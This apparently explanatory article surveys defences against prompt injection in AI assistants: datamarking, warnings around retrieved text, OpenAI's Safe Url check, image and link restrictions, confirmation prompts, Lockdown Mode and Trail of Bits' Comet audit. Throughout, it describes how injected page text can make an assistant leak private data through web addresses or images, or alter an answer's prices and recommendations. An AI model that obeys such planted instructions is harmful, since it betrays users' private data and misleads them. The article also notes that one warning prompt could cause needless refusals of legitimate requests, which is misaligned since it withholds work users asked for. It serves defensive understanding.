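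Microsoft's test was fairly easy. All 1,000 documents contained variations of one attack, which tried to make the model reply with only a single keyword. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole response. They report the same trends with a looser measure, but neither measure covers an injection that changes one price in an otherwise normal summary.

In a later, harder test at Google, Shi and colleagues tried a form of datamarking on Gemini 2.0 and found it only marginally successful, even against injections developed without the defence in place. They had refined their injections through many attempts, which probably explains much of the difference from Microsoft's results.

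A plain warning after the retrieved text worked much better. In the calendar test, it cut TAP's success rate from 100% to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5. In this test, the warning lowered the rate far more than the training did. But the warning included an instruction not to reveal private information in the response, so an assistant following it might refuse to give the council a resident's address even when the resident had asked it to sign them up.

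Google surrounds the content Gemini reads with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions from an attacker. It calls this "security thought reinforcement".

### Checking what leaves

If the main model follows the forum comment, the attacker still needs a way to receive the resident's name. OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the assistant, such as the comment. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link or sending a message. An attacker needs both, so a company can prevent the theft by blocking the sink, even if nobody recognised the source as an attack.

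Web addresses are an important way for data to leak from a search assistant. Sites often record the full address of each request, including any private information the assistant has added to it, and the user may see nothing unusual.

Before the assistant opens a page, OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether the web address could expose the user's private information. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When the assistant is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for exactly the same address in the crawler's records. If it finds a match, the assistant can load the page, because an address that was already public is much less likely to contain this user's secrets.

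If there is no match, the software treats the address as unverified. It may block the request and tell the assistant to find another site or another way to do the task. Or it may show the user the address, warn that it could include information from the conversation, and let the user decide. OpenAI doesn't explain how the software chooses between blocking and asking.

In the bins example, the council's price page would almost certainly match, but an address that the assistant had just built from the resident's name would not. Some legitimate addresses would also fail to match, such as the address of a page that the council's site creates for one household's collection days. A warning would be reasonable there too, since that address might contain the resident's postcode.

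OpenAI considered a simpler rule, a list of trusted sites, but rejected it as incomplete. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A short list would also block much of the web and cause frequent warnings.

Safe Url is meant only to stop a user's data from leaking unnoticed through a web address. OpenAI says the check doesn't ensure that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to trick the user. It covers navigation in Atlas, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. Small programs that ChatGPT creates for users run in a separate environment, which can detect unexpected communications and ask for consent.

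Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in 2023. He says that small amounts of information can still leak, as OpenAI acknowledges in its paper, and suggests preventing the assistant from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session. He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers might not apply the check to every product. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was at first missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps.

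The software developer Simon Willison describes a similar rule for Claude in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Its fetch tool can open only addresses that the user typed or that a web search returned, so Claude can't put someone's name into an address and visit it. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this protection and extracted a user's name, home city and employer in a test. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. This also limits ordinary use. For example, Claude can't follow a link from a council's home page to its price list unless a search also returns that address or the user pastes it in.

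### Images and links in the answer

The answer itself can also leak information. If it includes an image stored on another site, the browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, without a click. In 2023, Rehberger demonstrated that text on a page, such as a comment or an advertisement, could make the assistant send out information from that page through an image request (Embrace The Red, *Bing Chat*).

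He reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it was fixed. He could see that Bing Chat now had a content security policy, a list of the places a browser may load material from. It could still display images from a few trusted addresses, mostly Bing's own, but his earlier tests no longer worked. Microsoft may have made other changes that he couldn't observe.

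This fix works even when the filter misses the injection. If the main model follows the planted instruction and writes the image into its answer, the browser still won't contact the attacker's site. Microsoft later took similar steps against other ways of leaking data, including certain untrusted links.

Google doesn't display any images from outside addresses in Gemini's answers. It checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a note that the link was removed. Unlike the image rule, the link check works only if Google recognises the address as suspicious, so a newly created scam site would probably have a better chance of getting through.

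A list of trusted image sources also fails to protect users if outsiders can collect data through a site on it. In January 2026, Willison reported a leak from Superhuman's email assistant, whose list included such a site. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it. In May, he reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, three years after the fix to Bing Chat. Companies evidently have to apply this protection again in each new product, and everywhere the product displays the assistant's text.

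### Asking the user first

Some actions are too useful to block completely, so the software can require the user's approval instead. Microsoft lets Copilot draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Google says that when someone asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the events it finds and waits for confirmation. Anthropic requires confirmation for certain high-risk actions in Claude's browser extension, such as downloading a file, and blocks the extension from some types of high-risk site.

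Asking users for approval protects them only if they read the request. OpenAI says frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through without thinking, which is one of its reasons for not relying on a short list of trusted sites. If a user reads one request in five and spots every harmful one among those, confirmation stops only 20% of the attacks that reach that step. None of these companies reports measurements of how often its users approve harmful requests.

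A confirmation request such as "Continue with sign-up?" gives the resident little to check. If the request shows the name and address about to be sent and the site that would receive them, the resident has a fair chance to notice that the site doesn't belong to the council. The software should preferably take those details from the planned action itself, because an injection that has misled the main model can also affect any explanation the model writes.

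OpenAI advises Atlas users to check that an action is correct and that any information they are about to share is appropriate to share. It also recommends giving the agent specific requests, because broad ones, such as reviewing all emails and doing whatever is needed, make it easier for hidden instructions to influence it. When a task doesn't require the user's accounts, OpenAI recommends running the agent logged out, so that it can't read or send anything from them.

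### Taking the capability away

An injected page can make an assistant leak private data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". He thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. Microsoft's customers can also restrict the private data with labels and access rules that control which company files Copilot can use.

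ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode mainly limits damage by removing ways for data to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*), and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is optional and meant for people who handle sensitive information, such as executives and security staff. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

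In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. It makes no live request to the site, so the site's owner can't receive the user's data in a requested web address. This protection works even if the page filter misses an injection and the model starts to follow it.

This protection removes or limits many of ChatGPT's features. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results can be limited, out of date or unavailable. If the council raised its charge from £48 to £52 yesterday, ChatGPT might read an older copy of the page and report £48. The mode also turns off Deep Research and the agent that carries out tasks, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own. On personal accounts, the mode limits connections to outside services and blocks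 some features, including shopping agents.

Memory stays on, so the assistant may still know the resident's name. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but removes its protection from that chat. The mode doesn't change network access in Codex. In organisations, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI warns them that an app can still expose data, especially if it can write something that outsiders can see.

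Lockdown Mode's protection also depends on how well OpenAI has built it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around it through another part of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A rule that removes a capability gives a firm guarantee only if no other part of the product provides it.

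### Five recommendations from the Comet audit

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* reports that injected pages could make the browser's assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server. The company then made five recommendations for anyone who builds AI into a product:

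1. Before release, map how data moves through the system and where trusted and untrusted parts meet.
2. Keep the company's instructions, the user's input and outside content at separate levels of trust, with different rules for each.
3. Attack the system regularly with a growing collection of injections, including multistep attacks and social engineering.
4. Give the assistant only the access it needs for its main function, and check what it can actually reach.
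5. Treat text that enters an AI system like any other untrusted input, with validation and monitoring.

The fourth recommendation limits the damage most directly. Comet's assistant could act in accounts where the user was already logged in, so a request to summarise one page could lead it to read private email.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the review "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch" and that the company now uses Trail of Bits' method in its continuing security tests. But in August 2025, the browser company Brave found another weakness in Comet, whose assistant still had broad access. The Decoder reports that hidden commands could lead the assistant to reveal email addresses and one-time passwords while it summarised a page.

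Perplexity later added safeguards for actions such as logging in and completing a purchase, along with a visible record of what the assistant does, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The record can help a user notice a strange action, though perhaps only after the assistant has taken it.

### A wrong answer needs no way out

Suppose the forum comment instead tells the assistant to recommend a private waste company and leave out the council's cheaper service. The attacker only needs to get a sentence into the answer, which doesn't require the resident's name or access to their email.

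Safe Url doesn't help here because no private information leaves. If the assistant links to the waste company, the address is probably public already. Even a scam site can pass if the crawler has recorded its address, because the check tests whether an address is public, not whether the site is honest. Google's link check might catch a known scam, but it would likely leave a link to a real business in place. The answer needs no outside image and involves no action for the resident to approve. Lockdown Mode doesn't help either, because the cached copy of the forum can include the comment. OpenAI says an injection in a cached page can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

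The remaining defenses are the page filter, the model's training and any marking around the page, and the evidence that they work is weakest for this kind of harm. Perplexity's filter was least effective against persistent attackers who only wanted to change the answer. Google's published tests of Gemini's training measured the theft of private data, and Microsoft's test of Spotlighting measured whether one keyword replaced the whole response. A model could do well in both and still repeat a false price from a forum. The resident can catch that mistake by opening the council's page, but only if they have a reason to doubt the answer.
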